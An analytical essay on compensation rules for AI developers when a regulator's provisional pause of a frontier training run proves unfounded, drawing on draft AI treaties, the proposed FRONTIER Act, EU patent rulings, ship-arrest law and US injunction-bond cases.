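# Compensation for AI developers when a provisional training pause proves unfounded

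## Provisional training pauses and who bears the cost of an unfounded one

A provisional training pause is an order to stop training an artificial intelligence (AI) model on preliminary evidence of danger. The order holds while experts assess more fully whether the danger is real, in what is called the confirmation review. Some reviews will not confirm the danger, which makes the pause unfounded, and by then the developer has lost time and money. The law can choose who bears that loss. Legal systems have made this choice many times outside AI, for temporary injunctions, stop notices and the boarding of ships at sea. Published proposals for pausing AI training describe in detail who may stop a run and when, but two of the most detailed contain no rule on who pays if the pause proves unfounded.

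### What a pause interrupts

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Chips run the model on a batch of data, compare its output with a target, adjust the parameters to reduce the error, and repeat, often for weeks or months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines a training run as any computation that optimises parameters, so the term covers later rounds of tuning as well as the long initial training. A frontier run is one at or near the largest scale that any developer has reached. Engineers measure that scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

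Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) performs 10^24 operations in about 10,000 seconds. At that rate, 10^26 operations take just under 12 days, so a cluster stopped for 45 days loses enough time to do nearly four runs of that size.

An unfounded pause harms developers mainly through delay rather than physical damage. Developers save copies of the model's parameters at intervals, called checkpoints, and can usually resume from the last one. During the pause, however, their chips sit idle or move to less valuable work, they still owe rent and salaries, and competitors carry on. The loss therefore depends at least as much on how long the review lasts as on the decision to pause.

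### Why some pauses will be mistaken

Nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to limit training by its size rather than by the model's abilities. Tests on a half-trained model provide only limited help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risk from a long record of known failures. Tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody thought to test for. The paper calls for a substantial safety margin to allow for the tests' imprecision, which in effect means stopping some harmless runs.

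A pause is most useful early, when the evidence for it is weakest. If the authorities wait for better evidence, a dangerous model may already exist by the time they act. They would then have to control its use as well as its training, which Scher and colleagues regard as a much more invasive task.

Suppose a regulator pauses a frontier training run for 45 days because the evidence indicates a 10% chance of danger. A review then finds no danger, and the developer proves a loss of $600 million. These figures are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

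If the 10% estimates are accurate on average and the reviews are reliable, nine out of ten such pauses will prove unfounded, but ordering them can still be the right decision. Suppose a pause costs $600 million whether or not the danger is real, and wholly prevents the harm if it is. The pause is then worth ordering whenever the harm would exceed $6 billion, because a 10% chance of losing $6 billion is an expected loss of $600 million. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk sets a lower threshold of more than $1 billion of property damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, in a single incident. A pause to prevent $1 billion of property damage and nothing worse would cost six times the expected harm of $100 million. The expected harm would be ten times the cost of the pause if $60 billion were at stake.

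A pause can therefore be unfounded without having been unreasonable to order. A compensation law must define which unfounded pauses count as wrongly imposed and so entitle the developer to payment. It could require payment for every pause that the review fails to support, or only for those that no sensible official would have ordered.

The review can also be wrong, because finding no danger does not prove the run safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses a related problem, the conditions under which states should relax an agreed limit on training. He expects companies to work hard to meet any such condition, whatever its purpose, and warns that other actors may spend resources on keeping the limits in place after development has become safe. A confirmation review would face both pressures, and a $600 million claim that depended on the result would increase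 them.

### The parties, and where the loss can fall

A provisional pause might begin when an engineer at the developer passes alarming test results to a safety organisation, which petitions a regulator, and the regulator stops the training run. The engineer is an informant, someone who supplies evidence of danger without formally asking for a pause. The organisation is the requester, the party that formally asks for one. A state, an agency or a rival company could also fill that role. The regulator is the pausing body, which in another case might be a court or a treaty organ. The developer bears the immediate loss. The public is safer if the danger was real, but waits longer for useful technology if it was not.

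Moving the loss away from the developer can serve four aims. The first is fairness, since a single company has paid for a precaution taken on everyone's behalf. The second is to make requesters more careful, since they may ask for pauses too freely, or to delay a competitor, if asking costs them nothing. The third is to encourage care in the body that orders pauses, which may order too many or let its reviews drag on if it never has to pay for them. The fourth is to encourage participation and compliance, since states and companies may be more willing to join a pause regime and obey it if they know that mistakes will not ruin them.

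Compensation can only partly secure that readiness. Finke argues that states which give up too much control over their own affairs become more likely to break an agreement. He also estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A 45-day pause in the training run behind this lead would use up roughly a fifth of it, and a $600 million payment would not restore the lost time.

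Without a special rule, the developer bears the loss. One argument for this is that the developer chose to run a risky process for profit, can spread the cost over its other business, and has more influence than anyone over whether its runs produce alarming evidence. But a developer can also make such evidence disappear by no longer looking for it or sharing it, and an uncompensated $600 million loss gives it a strong reason to do both. As a compromise, a law can provide compensation for part of the loss and leave the rest, the retained share, with the developer.

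Ordinary civil litigation charges the requester. A court may demand an injunction bond, which is security given in advance to cover the other side's loss if a temporary order proves wrong, or an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to the court to pay that loss. Either gives the requester a reason to check its evidence. On the assumed figures, though, a requester who had to pay for every unfounded pause would face a 90% chance of a $600 million bill, or an expected cost of $540 million. The rule would tend to deter charities, which could not afford that risk, but not rich competitors, which could afford it and would also gain from the delay.

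If the pausing body or its state pays, the official who signs the order has to consider its cost. But an agency that pays from its own budget may pause too seldom, because the benefit of an avoided disaster goes to the public and never appears in the agency's books. If the national treasury pays instead, the agency may feel no pressure to consider the cost at all.

A compensation fund, financed by levies on developers or by contributions from states, spreads the loss among more parties. Five developers sharing $600 million equally would pay $120 million each, so the paused developer, as one of the five, would still bear a fifth of its own loss. Informants and requesters could raise alarms without fear of ruin. But a fund also creates moral hazard, meaning that everyone has less reason to be careful when someone else will bear the loss.

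### What the draft treaties provide

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let a new International Superintelligence Agency pause AI training runs. The draft is from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires advance notice to the agency of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the agency may monitor. If it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause to the run, or to a whole class of runs, "until they deem it safe for the training run to proceed".

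Article IV sets no deadline for that judgement, no procedure for the review, and no payment terms. It also puts the burden of doubt on the developer, because the run stays stopped if the agency cannot decide whether it is safe. The power over a class of runs can spread the loss to more companies, since evidence from one company's model could halt others whose models had shown no problems. And because the agency acts on its own monitoring, there may be no requester who could be charged for an unfounded pause.

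The rest of the draft treaty does not provide for compensation either. Assessed contributions from member states pay for the agency's regular budget, but no article sets any of that money aside for paused developers. States may appeal against excessive delay when the agency is vetting a run before it starts, but the text provides no similar appeal against a long pause. Only states can bring a dispute. The measures listed for a violation are tighter monitoring or restrictions, surrender of hardware, sanctions, and "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities. If the agency's council finds that a Protective Action was itself unnecessary, the text refers back to the same list, which does not include compensation.

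The omission may reflect the stage of the work more than a view about who should pay, since the drafters offer the text as an illustration and leave many details to annexes. The runs subject to the pause power are also small. At the pace given by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. At the 2025 price in both drafts, around $500,000 for 16 chips, those 1,000 would cost about $31 million. Pausing one such run seems very unlikely to cause a $600 million loss. A loss of that size is more plausible if the agency stops a whole class of runs, or pauses a larger run that its council had specially authorised.

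Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute include nearly the same pause clause in their own draft agreement. They would give the power to pause training to a technical body under a council that initially consists of the United States and China. They too provide no payment for the time a paused run loses, although they discuss compensation for hardware. They note that the US government could take control of chips under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause if it paid for them, and they suggest paying owners who move chips into monitored facilities.

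### What the FRONTIER Act provides

A power to stop training should be kept separate from a power to block release. An order blocking release leaves the developer with a finished model, which it may still be able to use internally, whereas an order stopping training leaves it with a checkpoint. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 text, covers both by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer stopped early might argue that no frontier model existed yet. However, the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that has only started training a frontier model, which weakens that argument.

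Under the bill, a provisional order need only state its preliminary basis, while a final order must set out the facts and reasons in writing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute's blog, provisional orders last 45 days and final orders 90, and the Secretary can renew them only after making a new finding. The developer gets an expedited hearing at which the government carries the burden of proof. Doubt therefore tends to end the pause, whereas under the draft treaty it would prolong it, and that difference alone limits the loss from an unfounded pause.

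A developer has less reason to obey a pause order if obeying costs more than the penalties for ignoring it. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts those penalties at up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A developer that ignored an order for 45 days would face at most $450 million for a single continuing violation, less than the $600 million that obeying costs in the assumed case. The rest of the deterrent has to come from criminal liability for wilful violations.

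Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire licensed auditors. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The bill gives these auditors immunity from claims for loss that results from a catastrophic risk materialising, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. As worded, the immunity covers an auditor that stayed silent before a disaster. It does not obviously cover one that raised a false alarm, because the developer's loss then came from the pause, not from a risk that materialised. The immunity clause by itself therefore makes it safer for an auditor to stay silent, although the duty to refer and the threat of losing a licence encourage it to report.

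Informants are even more exposed. The bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident in confidence, but *Congress moves at tech pace* found no whistleblower protection in it, so an employee who used the channel could lose their job. The draft treaty, by contrast, requires states to prevent retaliation, expressly including civil actions, against anyone who gives credible information in good faith. Under that rule, a developer could not sue the engineer who raised the alarm for $600 million, whatever the review later found.

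## Tests for deciding that a pause was wrongly imposed

Three legal tests could decide whether the 45-day pause in the running example was wrongly imposed, and they lead to different results for the developer's $600 million loss.

Under an outcome test, a pause was wrongly imposed if the danger was not real. The review found that it was not, so the developer recovers its loss even though nobody made a mistake. American courts apply a similar test when they decide whether a temporary order "wrongfully enjoined" someone. Under a reasonableness test, a pause was wrongly imposed if the evidence available at the time did not justify the order. A 10% chance of danger justified it if the harm at stake exceeded $6 billion, and in that case the developer gets nothing. Under a bad-faith test, the developer would have to show that the requester, here the safety organisation that petitioned the regulator,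 lied or was reckless, for instance by passing on test results without checking which model they came from.

The bad-faith test can cover pauses that the reasonableness test does not. If a careful regulator acted reasonably on a forged report, the developer would have a claim for bad faith but not for unreasonableness.

The choice of test greatly affects how much compensation is owed. Suppose 100 pauses cost $600 million each and 90 prove unfounded. Suppose also that no careful regulator would have ordered 12 of those 90, and that a dishonest requester obtained another two (the 12 and the two are invented). Compensation would total $54 billion under the outcome test, $7.2 billion under the reasonableness test and $1.2 billion under the bad-faith test. Even if a regulator never misjudged the evidence, each pause it ordered would create an expected $540 million in compensation under the outcome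 test (90% of $600 million) and none under the reasonableness test.

If the choice of test does not change anyone's behaviour, developers lose the same amount whichever test applies, and the law decides only who pays. That $540 million is therefore not an extra cost created by the outcome test. The effect on requesters' behaviour, which may be large, is a separate problem.

### Patent disputes and liability without fault

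In two disputes between drug companies, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether the outcome alone can make someone liable. Under the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a patent owner can obtain an order that stops a rival's sales before any trial. Article 9(7) requires that courts have the power to make the owner pay "appropriate compensation" if the order is revoked, if it lapses because of something the owner did or failed to do, or if there turns out to have been no infringement.

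The CJEU's *Bayer v Richter Gedeon* (2019) concerned contraceptives that Richter and Exeltis sold in Hungary. Richter had started selling before Bayer obtained its patent. In 2011 Bayer secured a ban on both companies' sales. An appeal court set the ban aside for procedural defects after it had lasted 52 days for one company and 57 for the other. The patent later proved invalid. When the companies claimed compensation for their losses, Bayer replied that they had caused the losses themselves by launching the products. Hungarian law denies compensation for loss that a claimant could have avoided by acting as people generally would.

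The CJEU held that Hungary could refuse compensation, provided that the judge could weigh all the circumstances, including whether Bayer had abused the procedure. The revocation of the ban did not by itself prove that Bayer's request had been unjustified. The court first considered whether delay had risked irreparable harm to Bayer, and sales made despite a patent or a pending application suggested that it had. The court also feared that automatic liability would discourage patent owners from seeking such orders. This approach is close to a reasonableness test because it focuses on the circumstances when Bayer applied.

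Comparative Patent Remedies' *Bayer v. Richter* (2019) called the judgment very problematic. Guglielmetti (2021), in *Bayer vs Richter*, objected that it leaves unclear which circumstances count. The same vagueness in a pause law would make it hard for a developer to know whether it had a claim, or for an insurer to price the risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *No automatic compensation for a wrongful PI, rules the CJEU*, the Advocate General, who advises the court, would have awarded damages and taken the companies' risky launch into account when setting the amount.

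In the second case, *Mylan AB contre Gilead Sciences Finland Oy* (2024), the CJEU accepted a similar arrangement. Finnish law makes the applicant compensate the other side for an unnecessary order without proof of fault, as IPKat (2024), an intellectual property blog, explains. Gilead held a certificate that extended its protection for an HIV drug beyond the life of the patent. Mylan won two Finnish public tenders with a generic version, but a court then banned its sales for almost 16 months. After the courts annulled the certificate, Mylan claimed about €2.37 million.

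The law firm Borenius (2024) reports that the Advocate General in this case thought the Finnish rule prevented judges from examining all the circumstances and was therefore incompatible with the directive. The CJEU disagreed. For compensation, Article 9(7) requires a failed order or a finding of no infringement, a loss, and a causal link between the order and the loss, but it does not mention fault. Member states may therefore choose liability with or without fault, as long as judges can take the circumstances into account. Finnish judges can do this because they reduce the award if the defendant made the loss possible or did too little to limit it.

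The court's reasoning is also the best argument for an outcome test in AI. Because Gilead had obtained its order without definitive proof of infringement, Mylan did not have to prove fault. A regulator that can stop a $600 million training run on a 10% chance also benefits from a low standard of proof. It should not be able to rely on that standard again to refuse payment.

The analogy has limits. Annulment is retroactive, so the law treats Gilead's certificate as never having existed and Mylan's banned sales as fully legitimate. A review cannot retroactively erase a 10% chance of danger, which was a fair reading of the evidence even if the danger proves unreal. Gilead also sought the order for its own profit, whereas a safety organisation would gain little from a pause beyond what the rest of the public gained. The bargain therefore looks fairer if the public pays the developer than if the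 organisation does. Mylan's claim was less than 1% of $600 million, so the court's confidence that liability would not unduly deter applicants offers little reassurance about pauses.

Letting each state choose its own test can lead to unequal results. *The CJEU judgment of 11 January 2024 in Gilead v. Mylan* (Kluwer Patent Blog, 2024) criticised the court for allowing states to set their own rules when the directive aims at uniform protection. If a pause treaty did the same, a 45-day pause might leave a developer with a $600 million loss in one country and no loss in another.

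### Ship arrest and the bad-faith rule

Ship arrest shows how a bad-faith test works. A creditor with a maritime claim can have a ship detained until its owner provides security for the debt. In England, a judge has no discretion to refuse the arrest if the formalities are in order.

The English rule on compensation comes from an 1858 collision case, summarised in the case note *Xenos v Aldersley (The Evangelismos) (United Kingdom)*. The ship that caused the damage got away, and the owners of the damaged vessel had a similar-looking ship arrested in port. The arrested ship was foreign, her owner had no funds in the country, and she lay there for some months before her release on bail. The claimants failed to prove that she was the ship that had hit theirs, but they paid only legal costs. The Privy Council refused damages because there was no evidence of bad faith, or of negligence gross enough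 to imply malice.

The rule still stands, although the English Court of Appeal (2018) acknowledged serious objections to it in a dispute between a shipowner and its bank. The rule can leave an owner with a large loss and no remedy, and its original rationale no longer applies. In 1858 a claimant had to arrest the ship to start the lawsuit, and it made sense not to penalise people merely for suing and losing. Since the reforms of 1873 to 1883, claimants have been able to sue without an arrest, and the main purpose of arrest has been to obtain security.

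The court nevertheless refused to make the bank promise compensation as a condition of keeping the ship under arrest. It drew on an exchange between Sir Bernard Eder, an English judge, and Martin Davies, an American professor of maritime law. Eder defined a wrongful arrest as one where the claimant later loses or abandons the claim, which is an outcome test. Davies replied that this would make the stakes "vertiginously high", and that claimants would bring only the largest or most obvious claims. The court was especially concerned that crew members and small suppliers might give up good claims rather than risk open-ended liability. A safety organisation with evidence about a $600 million training run would be in a similar position.

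A shipowner can usually free an arrested ship by offering other security, often a letter from an insurer, and Davies argued that the owners who bear the full cost of an arrest are mostly insolvent or close to it. A developer cannot post a bond and carry on training a model that may be dangerous, so requiring proof of bad faith would be considerably harsher for developers than for most shipowners.

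Other countries make claimants liable more readily. Sheppard (2018), in *Study Relating to Liability for Wrongful Arrest*, surveyed national maritime law associations. The Court of Appeal cited results from 38 countries, of which nine imposed strict liability (liability without fault), ten required negligence, and 14 required some other culpable behaviour. The nine included Germany, Finland and Croatia, but no common law countries. Critics of strict liability usually object, as Davies did, that it penalises a claimant whose case looked sound at the time.

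Several versions of the reasonableness test fall between those positions. Sheppard reports that Australia holds a claimant liable for acting unreasonably and without good cause, while Italian courts look for a lack of ordinary prudence. In Japan, losing the main claim does not by itself make a claimant liable, but it can raise a presumption of negligence, which the claimant may rebut by showing good faith and reasonable grounds.

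The argument for a reasonableness test is that a regulator should be liable only for mistakes it could have avoided, since ordering worthwhile precautions is its job. But a developer subjected to a reasonable but unnecessary pause still bears the cost of protecting everyone else. Hindsight may also influence courts' view of what was reasonable. In the Mylan case, the Finnish court asked whether a judge may consider facts that emerged only after the order, but the CJEU did not need to answer because it had approved strict liability.

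Japan's presumption would suit training pauses because the regulator holds the file and knows why it acted. After an unfounded pause, the regulator should have to show that its evidence justified the order. In the running example, it could do so by producing the test results and the analysis behind the 10% estimate, and it would lose if it had no such record.

Under a bad-faith test, the developer should carry the burden of proof, because it is accusing someone of dishonesty or recklessness and an honest requester should not have to prove its innocence. The best reason to choose this test is that it protects people who report uncertain evidence honestly. In practice, the test comes close to ruling out compensation. Greek courts usually hear both sides before arresting a ship, and Sheppard notes that once a judge has found a good preliminary case, the shipowner can hardly argue that the claimant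 knew the claim was baseless. A developer would face the same difficulty after a regulator had accepted the requester's evidence.

### When the review is inconclusive

An outcome test cannot settle every case, because some reviews will be inconclusive. Suppose that of 100 reviews, eight confirm the danger, 60 rule it out and 32 reach no conclusion. If developers must prove that their runs were safe, 60 of them receive a total of $36 billion. If the regulator must prove danger, 92 receive $55.2 billion. The burden of proof therefore determines who bears the $19.2 billion cost of the inconclusive cases.

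If ten of the 100 runs were dangerous, and the reviews were right whenever they reached a conclusion, two of the 32 unresolved runs were dangerous and 30 were harmless. If developers had the burden of proof, those with harmless runs would go unpaid, whereas if the regulator had it, the two with dangerous runs would be compensated too. At these odds the regulator should carry the burden under an outcome test, particularly as it chose to act before the evidence was complete. The argument weakens if regulators pause only at, say, a 60% chance of danger, because many more of the unresolved runs would then be dangerous.

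The one exception should be when a developer withholds access to the model, the logs or the staff who understand them. It should then have to prove that the run was safe, because it controls that access and could profit from keeping a review inconclusive.

A review that misses its deadline should count as a failure to confirm the danger, because otherwise a regulator could avoid paying compensation by never finishing the review. According to Sheppard, Croatian law takes this approach to ships, treating an arrest as unjustified if the claimant does not start the main proceedings in time.

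An inconclusive review matters much less under the other two tests. The regulator would still have to justify the order on the evidence it had when it issued it. A developer alleging bad faith would probably fail, because it is hard to call a requester reckless for reporting evidence that experts could not dismiss after weeks of study.

### Fixes, withdrawn requests and partly needed pauses

A developer may fix a model before the reviewers test it. Suppose it discovers on day 20 that bad training data caused the alarming behaviour, and it retrains the model from an earlier checkpoint. A test on day 45 would show that the new version is safe, but not whether the run the regulator stopped was safe. The reviewers should therefore test the checkpoint saved on the day of the order. Under an outcome test, the regulator should still have to prove danger if the developer has kept that checkpoint,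 but a developer that has deleted it should have to prove that the original run was harmless. The law should not treat a repair as an admission that the run was dangerous, because that would give developers a reason to delay repairs.

The developer's conduct can also affect the amount. Assume the $600 million loss builds up evenly, at about $13.3 million a day. A developer that could have fixed the fault and resumed on day 20, but waited until day 45, could have avoided about $333 million of that loss. Finnish judges would reduce the award for such a failure, and some British statutes bar claims altogether where the business's own "neglect or default" led to the order.

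A requester might withdraw a bad request just before it loses. Article 9(7) addresses this by allowing compensation when an order lapses through the applicant's own act, even without a finding on infringement. For training pauses, automatic liability would go too far, because a safety organisation that discovers an error on day 10 and says so at once may save the developer 35 days, or about $467 million. Under an outcome test, withdrawal should instead create a rebuttable presumption that the danger was not real, with the burden on the requester because it knows why it withdrew. Under a reasonableness test, the requester should have to explain what it knew and when. A prompt correction should count in its favour if the developer alleges bad faith. If the regulator keeps the run stopped after the withdrawal, the regulator should have to justify the remaining days.

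Sometimes only part of a pause is needed. If the reviewers could have cleared the run on day 15 of a 45-day pause, the last 30 days were unnecessary and cost the developer about $400 million. Under an all-or-nothing outcome test, the developer would probably recover none of it, because the danger was real for the first 15 days or the early evidence was good enough to justify a pause. Dutch law on ship arrest has a similar gap. According to *Liability for Wrongful Arrest*, Dutch lawyers regard an arrest as provisionally permitted and retroactively wrongful if the claim fails, but strict liability generally applies only if the court dismisses the entire claim.

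*Anchored by Malice*, from 4-5 Gray's Inn Square, describes the English rule in The Evangelismos as covering proceedings that a claimant wrongly continued as well as those it wrongly began. A pause law could go further and apply its chosen test separately to each stage of the pause. The regulator should have to justify every extension, because it knows when the results came in and why it did not act on them sooner. The same approach would work for an order covering a whole class of runs. If only one of five paused models proved dangerous, the regulator would have to justify stopping each of the other four. The developer should have to prove which losses fell in the unnecessary period, since it keeps the accounts.

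## Injunction bonds in United States courts

In American federal courts, anyone who asks for a temporary order against an opponent must normally post an injunction bond or other security first. Suppose the safety organisation in the running example asked a court, instead of a regulator, to stop the training run. If the pause proved unfounded, the developer could usually collect on the organisation's bond without proving fault. But it could rarely collect more than the bond's amount, which a judge would have set at the start, perhaps within hours.

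### The request and the judge's figure

*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the current text of Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which provides for two kinds of temporary order. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. An order granted without notice lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer extension. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and can last until trial.

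Rule 65(c) allows a preliminary injunction or temporary restraining order only if the applicant gives security "in an amount that the court considers proper" to cover the losses of anyone "wrongfully enjoined or restrained". The federal government is exempt, so a federal regulator that went to court for a pause would not have to post security. A safety organisation is not exempt, although some courts accept nominal bonds from public-interest plaintiffs. The White House's *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)* (2025) called for full security in cases against the government.

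The party facing an injunction has to estimate its own loss. *Tinnus v. Telebrands* (2015), an order in a dispute over a consumer product, cites a California case in which the defendants asked for bonds of $5 million and $10 million. They gave no evidence for those sums, and the court set the bond at $100,000. A developer that told a judge a pause would cost $600 million, but could not produce its chip rental contracts and payroll the same day, might also get a bond far below its estimate.

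Judges can also waive the bond, but some appeals courts rarely let them. In 2025 a Delaware judge stopped the drug company Hetero from launching a generic version of a neurological drug made by its rival Otsuka. The judge waived the bond, calling Hetero's potential loss speculative and worrying that a bond of several million dollars would discourage people from going to court. Bryson and Dyk (2026), in *Otsuka America Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Hetero Labs Limited*, disagreed about whether the injunction was justified but agreed that the waiver was wrong. In the regional precedents they had to follow, courts had never excused a bond where an injunction blocked commercial activity. Training a frontier model for profit would surely count as commercial activity. Courts in other regions have more freedom to set the amount at zero.

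### What a surety charges, and what it demands

Applicants rarely deposit the money themselves. *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer* (Crouch, 2026) explains that they usually buy the bond from a surety, typically a large insurer, for an annual premium of a small percentage of the bond's face value. The surety promises the court to pay up to that value. If it has to pay, the applicant must reimburse it, so the surety loses money only when the applicant cannot do so.

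With a surety bond, the surety lends the requester its credit rather than providing insurance. It needs to know that the requester could cover the full amount, so it often wants collateral for large bonds.

There is little evidence on the price of surety bonds. In *Habitat Education Center v. United States Forest Service* (Posner 2010), an environmental group had to post a $10,000 bond when it won an injunction against logging in a Wisconsin forest. The group deposited cash, but Posner, a federal appeals judge, noted that it might have bought a surety bond for as little as $300, or 3%. At that rate, a $200 million bond would cost $6 million a year and a $600 million bond would cost $18 million. These figures are rough, because the rate on a $10,000 bond may not apply to one 60,000 times as large.

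Collateral is probably a bigger obstacle than the premium. One of the plaintiffs in the logging case had annual revenue of about $7 million. An organisation of that size would need more than 28 years of revenue to back a $200 million bond in full, and about 86 years to back a $600 million one. No surety is likely to take that risk without collateral, and the organisation would have none to offer. A large AI company could probably post the same bond without difficulty. Crouch reports that a court set security at $400 million in 2006, when it stopped Apotex from selling a generic version of the blood thinner Plavix. Apotex had asked for $4 billion. But the applicant was a major drug company protecting one of its own products.

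According to Posner, judges sometimes accept less than full security when an applicant can't afford it, weighing the opponent's risk of loss against the applicant's need for the order. Bryson and Dyk point out that Delaware's federal court counts reasonable bond premiums among the costs a losing party may have to pay. A pause law could copy that rule, so that a party requesting a pause would recover its premium from the developer if the review confirmed its warning.

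### When a party was wrongfully enjoined

The bond pays out only if the order turns out to have been wrongful. *Nintendo of America, Inc. v. Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc.* (Thompson, 1994) set an outcome test for the federal courts in the western states, under which a party was wrongfully enjoined if it "had the right all along to do what it was enjoined from doing".

A trial usually settles the question, but an applicant may drop its case before then. In *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc.* (Droney, 2014), a reseller of telephone services obtained an order stopping its supplier from cutting it off, and deposited $314,672.80 in cash. A month later the judge ended the order, and the next day the reseller withdrew its lawsuit. Droney held that the supplier could still claim on the deposit, because otherwise an applicant could benefit from a temporary order and then avoid paying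 by withdrawing. The reseller had to prove that the supplier had not been entitled to cut it off.

However, the supplier did not automatically win everything. Its contract required 30 days' notice, which ran until 3 June, while the order lasted until 21 June. The order might therefore have been justified for the first two weeks and wrongful afterwards. Droney sent the case back for the trial judge to decide on which days the order had been wrongful.

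The test is harder to apply to AI training. When a court decides whether a company infringed a copyright, it determines the company's legal rights for the whole period of the injunction. A finding that a model was harmless concerns the model rather than the developer's legal rights. If the law forbids a developer to continue training while a valid pause order is in force, the developer arguably had no right to train during those 45 days, whatever the review later found.

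In American labour disputes, as Droney explains, a union may obtain an order that preserves the status quo until an arbitrator rules. Several appeals courts have said that the employer may not be able to collect on the bond even if it wins the arbitration, because the order protected the union's right to arbitrate. A requester could argue that a training pause likewise protected the public's right to a confirmation review. Lawmakers who want developers to collect on the bond after an unfounded pause should therefore say so expressly, rather than rely on the words "wrongfully enjoined".

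### Why good faith is no defence

*Coyne-Delany Co., Inc. v. Capital Development Board of the State of Illinois* (Posner, 1983) is the leading case on whether an applicant must pay once a court finds that an order was wrongful. The dispute was about toilets in an Illinois prison. Coyne-Delany's flush valves had malfunctioned, and so had their redesigned replacements. The state board in charge of the project specified a competitor's valves for the next phase. Two days before the board was due to open the bids, Coyne-Delany sued and quickly obtained a restraining order.

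The board asked for a $50,000 bond. The judge set it at $5,000 because he expected the order to last only a week. A second judge then granted a preliminary injunction and refused to increase the bond. The injunction held up the project until an appeals court reversed it in February 1980, nine months after the lawsuit began. By then the lowest bid had lapsed, and the contractor's new bid was $270,000, up from $214,000. The board claimed the $56,000 difference. Posner noted that inflation explained some of the increase, but at the 14% rate he used, about $26,000 remained, more than five times the bond.

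The trial judge awarded nothing, because Coyne-Delany had sued in good faith and its case had not been frivolous. Posner held that this was the wrong standard. The rule requires a bond so that money will be available if the order was wrong, which implies that the applicant should normally pay. A wrongfully enjoined party is entitled to damages up to the amount of the bond unless there is a good reason to refuse them. Good faith alone is not such a reason, because the payment compensates the other side and does not punish the applicant. If good faith were enough, courts would in effect presume against payment. Posner also thought his approach would discourage people from seeking injunctions on flimsy grounds.

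Posner did not order payment, though. After the injunction was granted, the state's highest court had overturned the precedent that Coyne-Delany relied on, and he thought the trial judge could take that into account. A court can also refuse or reduce an award because the claimant could have avoided the loss. According to *Nokia Corp. v. InterDigital, Inc.* (2011), the party resisting payment has to prove any such reason.

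This presumption would greatly help the developer in a training pause, because the safety organisation could not avoid paying by showing that it had honestly believed the test results. It might have a better argument if the science changed during the pause, for example if researchers discovered that a widely accepted test for dangerous capabilities gave false positives. That would resemble the change in the law in the prison case. But courts that accepted this argument too readily would undermine the presumption, because most unfounded pauses will end when somebody learns something new.

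### Nintendo, and how a claimant proves its loss

The bond system worked almost as intended in the dispute between Nintendo and Galoob. In May 1990 Galoob announced the Game Genie, a device that let players change Nintendo's games, for instance by making a character immortal. Galoob received orders for more than 550,000 units. A month after the announcement, Nintendo obtained an injunction on the ground that the device probably infringed its copyrights. The court first set the bond at $100,000, then raised it to $5 million and later to $15 million. Nintendo resisted the increases but posted the money. Galoob won at trial in July 1991, after the injunction had kept the Game Genie off the market for about a year.

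The court estimated lost sales by looking at a joystick that Nintendo sold for the same console. One in ten console owners had bought the joystick, so the court assumed that one in ten of 30 million owners would have bought a Game Genie. It added 400,000 for consoles that Nintendo had yet to sell, which gave 3.4 million. It then subtracted the 1 million units that Galoob sold in 1991 and the 800,000 it expected to sell in 1992, which left 1.6 million lost sales. At a wholesale price of $34.28 and a profit margin of 27.6%, the lost profit was $15,138,048. Interest and the cost of stopping and restarting production brought the total to about $15.9 million.

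Galoob received the full $15 million bond and bore the remaining loss of about $0.9 million. Had the bond stayed at $100,000, Galoob would have recovered less than 1% of its loss. Thompson agreed with Posner that good faith does not excuse an applicant, and added that courts expect good faith from everyone who sues.

Nintendo had also argued that Galoob lost nothing, because customers who wanted the device in 1990 could buy it a year later. The courts rejected this as speculation. AI developers will probably face the same argument, since they can usually resume a paused run from a checkpoint. The ruling suggests that delay can count as a real loss, at least in a market where demand may fade, but the developer still has to show what it would have earned without the pause.

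In a recent case in Chicago's federal court, a Chinese cosmetics company accused Amazon sellers of copying images from its packaging. The company posted a $10,000 bond, obtained a temporary restraining order, and later dropped the case. In February 2026, the judge awarded the sellers the full $10,000 but nothing beyond it (Donoghue, 2026, *Court Awards Full TRO Bond to Wrongfully Enjoined Defendants*). The sellers had tried to show bad faith by analysing dates hidden in a website's data. The judge found their lawyer's reading of the data too speculative and refused to consider an expert's statement because the sellers had submitted it too late.

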